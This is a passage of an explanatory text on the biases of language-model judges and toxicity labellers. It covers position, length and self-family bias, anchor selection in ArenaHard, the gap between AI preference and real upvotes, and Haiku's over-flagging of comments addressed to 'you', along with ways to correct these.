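Some judges favour an output because of its position in the prompt. Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results cancels this advantage. Zheng and colleagues also used a stricter rule that counts a win only if the same output wins in both orders. A judge that always picks the first output is still uninformative after averaging, because every contest comes out 50–50, so the evaluator should report how often the verdict changes with the order.

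Judges also tend to favour longer outputs, as people do. AlpacaEval, an early automatic benchmark, had a judge compare each model's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues used a regression, much as Chatbot Arena does for human votes, to estimate what the win rate would be if the answers were equal in length. This raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. As with human votes, the adjustment can remove some credit for real quality.

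Polished wording is harder to adjust for. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025) used 319 pairs of answers in which one looks good but does not follow the instruction. GPT-3.5 picked the right answer in 36% of direct comparisons, and in 52% when it rated each answer separately and the higher rating won. The researchers also read 100 explanations for wrong verdicts and found that 64 correctly described the flaw in the answer that the judge then chose.

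The proposed fix is to have the judge assess each answer separately, then compare the two with both assessments in view. This raised accuracy from 36% to 54% for GPT-3.5 and from 49% to 71% for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 85.9% to 86.2% for GPT-4o. On ordinary chatbot answers, GPT-4o agreed with people 69% of the time when it compared answers directly and 52% when it rated them separately. The fix left the 69% unchanged. It therefore seems most useful for small, cheap judges.

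A judge may also favour outputs from its own model family, and neither swapping the order of the outputs nor adjusting for length removes this bias. The simplest precaution is to choose a judge from a developer with no model in the comparison. If that is impossible, the evaluator can compare the judge's verdicts with human ones to see whether it overrates models from its own family, and check whether a judge from another developer makes the same errors on the same pairs. Using several judges from different developers reduces the effect of any one family's bias, but the judges may share other biases.

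### Choosing the comparison model

Comparing every pair of models takes far more comparisons as the number of models grows, so benchmarks such as AlpacaEval and ArenaHard compare each model with one fixed model, called the anchor. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of anchor matters. They had five judges compare every pair of 22 models on ArenaHard's 750 prompts, and built a separate ranking from each possible anchor.

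They measured agreement with Arena's human ranking by Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of models in the same order and 0 if they agree on half the pairs. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, tau ranged from 0.32 with OpenAI's o3 as the anchor to 0.58 with Qwen3 32B, which means the rankings agreed with Arena on 66% to 79% of model pairs. (A summary table in the paper gives a narrower range, 0.37 to 0.56.) Across the five judges, tau differed by 0.18 to 0.31 between the best and worst anchors. When all pairs were compared, tau differed by 0.18 between the best and worst judges.

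The strongest and weakest models made the worst anchors. The judge preferred o3 to every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and those verdicts don't help to rank the models that lost. With o3 as the anchor, an average pair of models received different verdicts on only 45% of prompts, compared with 61% with the mid-ranked o3 Mini. Telling two close models apart, when one does better on 55% of the prompts that separate them, would take about 1,000 to 1,400 prompts depending on the anchor, which is more than ArenaHard has.

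Some of the range is probably chance. Comparing all pairs of models gave a tau of only 0.50, lower than the best anchors gave, even though an anchor is meant to approximate the full comparison with fewer comparisons. A tau of 0.50 also means that the judge and Arena's visitors disagree about the order of a quarter of the pairs. This disagreement is the main problem, and a good anchor cannot fix it.

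Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing all pairs when there are no more than three models, and using the obvious baseline when the question is whether a new method beats an old one. To rank more models, they suggest using one of middling quality as the anchor, after testing it on a few prompts.

### AI preference and real upvotes

A developer may care more about what users respond to than about annotators' verdicts. For *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. Because popular questions attract more votes, they ranked answers by votes only against others to the same question, and divided them into four levels of engagement.

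Four language models then judged real answers, one from each level for every question. Their average rank correlation with the votes was 0.18 for Claude, about zero for Llama, −0.08 for DeepSeek and −0.13 for ChatGPT. Claude picked the most popular answer 16% of the time and the other models did so less often, while random picks would be right 25% of the time. Tied scores may explain part of the shortfall. A simple predictor using scores for logic, emotion and expression reached a correlation of 0.36.

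When the researchers asked models to write answers that would get more engagement, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step reasoning. But real votes went more to emotional and memorable answers, and were weakly negatively associated with explicit reasoning.

The judges may still predict annotators' choices. In a separate test with 100 annotators, people preferred ordinary AI answers to matched real ones 60% of the time, although they mistook the AI answer for the human-written one in only 7% of comparisons. Votes on a website also depend on when an answer appeared and how many people saw it. A judge validated on side-by-side preferences therefore needs a new check before it can stand in for a measure of website popularity, or the reverse.

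### Toxicity labels on 1.25 million comments

With Perspective closing, many researchers will turn to language models for toxicity labels. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compares such labels with human ones on 1,251,487 comments from news sites. Most comments had four crowd raters, who saw each one without the comment it replied to. The paper counts a comment as toxic if at least half its raters did, and 7.6% of the comments met that threshold.

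They gave Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 the raters' question and definitions. They also tested five smaller models that anyone can download: Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 27B, OLMo-2 7B, Granite 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Haiku and Qwen labelled every comment, and the others labelled a sample of 60,668.

Haiku labeled 22% of the comments toxic and Sonnet 27%. On the sample, Haiku flagged 65% of the comments the crowd had called toxic and 19% of the others. Only about one in five of its flags matched the crowd's label. Its kappa with the crowd was 0.24, compared with 0.43 for a single rater judged against the rest.

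Many of the wrongly flagged comments address someone. The table shows how often each labeller flagged comments that the crowd considered non-toxic. "Your" and similar words count as "you".

| Labeller | No "you" | Four or more |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 12.1% | 50.9% |
| Sonnet | 16.5% | 51.5% |
| Detoxify | 2.6% | 8.4% |
| One crowd rater | 5.9% | 10.0% |

Comment length doesn't explain the difference, which also appeared among comments of similar length. To test the effect of the word itself, Yue and Vance changed only "you" to "they". Among clearly non-toxic replies deep in a thread, the share Haiku flagged as toxic fell from 28.4% to 19.5%. For example, it labeled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the version with "they".

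The models were also more likely to miss toxic comments about people who were not being addressed. Haiku missed 26% of toxic comments that contained "you", but 37% of those that contained "they" and no "you".

The crowd's labels are open to question. No rater called "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child" toxic, but many readers would agree with Haiku that it is. However, Haiku stopped flagging the insult when it was about "they" instead of "you", so it was not responding only to the insult. Among comments that no rater had complained about, Haiku flagged 8% of those without "you" and 43% of those with four or more uses of it.

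These errors can reverse a research finding. As replies go deeper into a thread, toxicity falls by 0.12 percentage points per level in the crowd's labels but rises by 0.93 points in Haiku's, because deeper replies more often contain the word "you". Three attempts to fix this made the false rise larger: telling Haiku that addressing someone isn't toxic in itself, showing it the previous comment, and letting it reason for longer. Adding eight labelled examples to the prompt improved agreement with the crowd but also worsened the trend.

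### What to use instead of Perspective

Detoxify is a safer choice than Haiku for repeating an old comparison by rescoring the texts. Yue and Vance used Detoxify as a stand-in for Perspective and found almost no change in toxicity with depth.

The results are less alarming in one respect for comparing chatbots, because in a collection of conversations between people and chatbots, Haiku was no more likely to flag a harmless turn if it contained the word "you". But the labeller's output may depend on some other feature of the text that differs between the models, and correcting for average error rates could then make the comparison worse.

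Suppose 5% of outputs from both A and B are toxic, and the labeller catches 65% of them. It wrongly flags 20% of A's harmless outputs but only 12% of B's, perhaps because A is blunter. In total, it flags 22.3% of A's outputs and 14.7% of B's. If the evaluator corrects both figures using the average rate of wrong flags, 16%, the estimates become 13% for A and −3% for B. The correction doubles the false gap from about 8 points to 16. The same kind of correction more than doubled Haiku's false rise with depth, from 0.93 to 2.02 points per level.

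The evaluator should therefore collect human labels for each model's outputs separately, and compare across models how often the labeller flags outputs that people consider harmless. A high overall kappa can't replace this check. Of 74 pairs of news sites that the crowd's labels could rank by toxicity, Haiku put 16 in the wrong order.

A language model can still reduce the number of texts that people have to read. In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026), a language model labels discussions among programmers, a second program trained on human labels picks out the labels that are probably wrong, and people review only those. As with any classifier, people should also read a random sample of the remaining texts.

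Yue and Vance use the labeller's scores mainly to decide which comments people should label. Their method predicts the human label for every comment, then corrects the predictions using the labels people gave, allowing for each comment's known chance of being selected for labelling. In simulations, about 1,000 human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's rising trend, but even 8,000 could not distinguish the crowd's slight fall from no trend.
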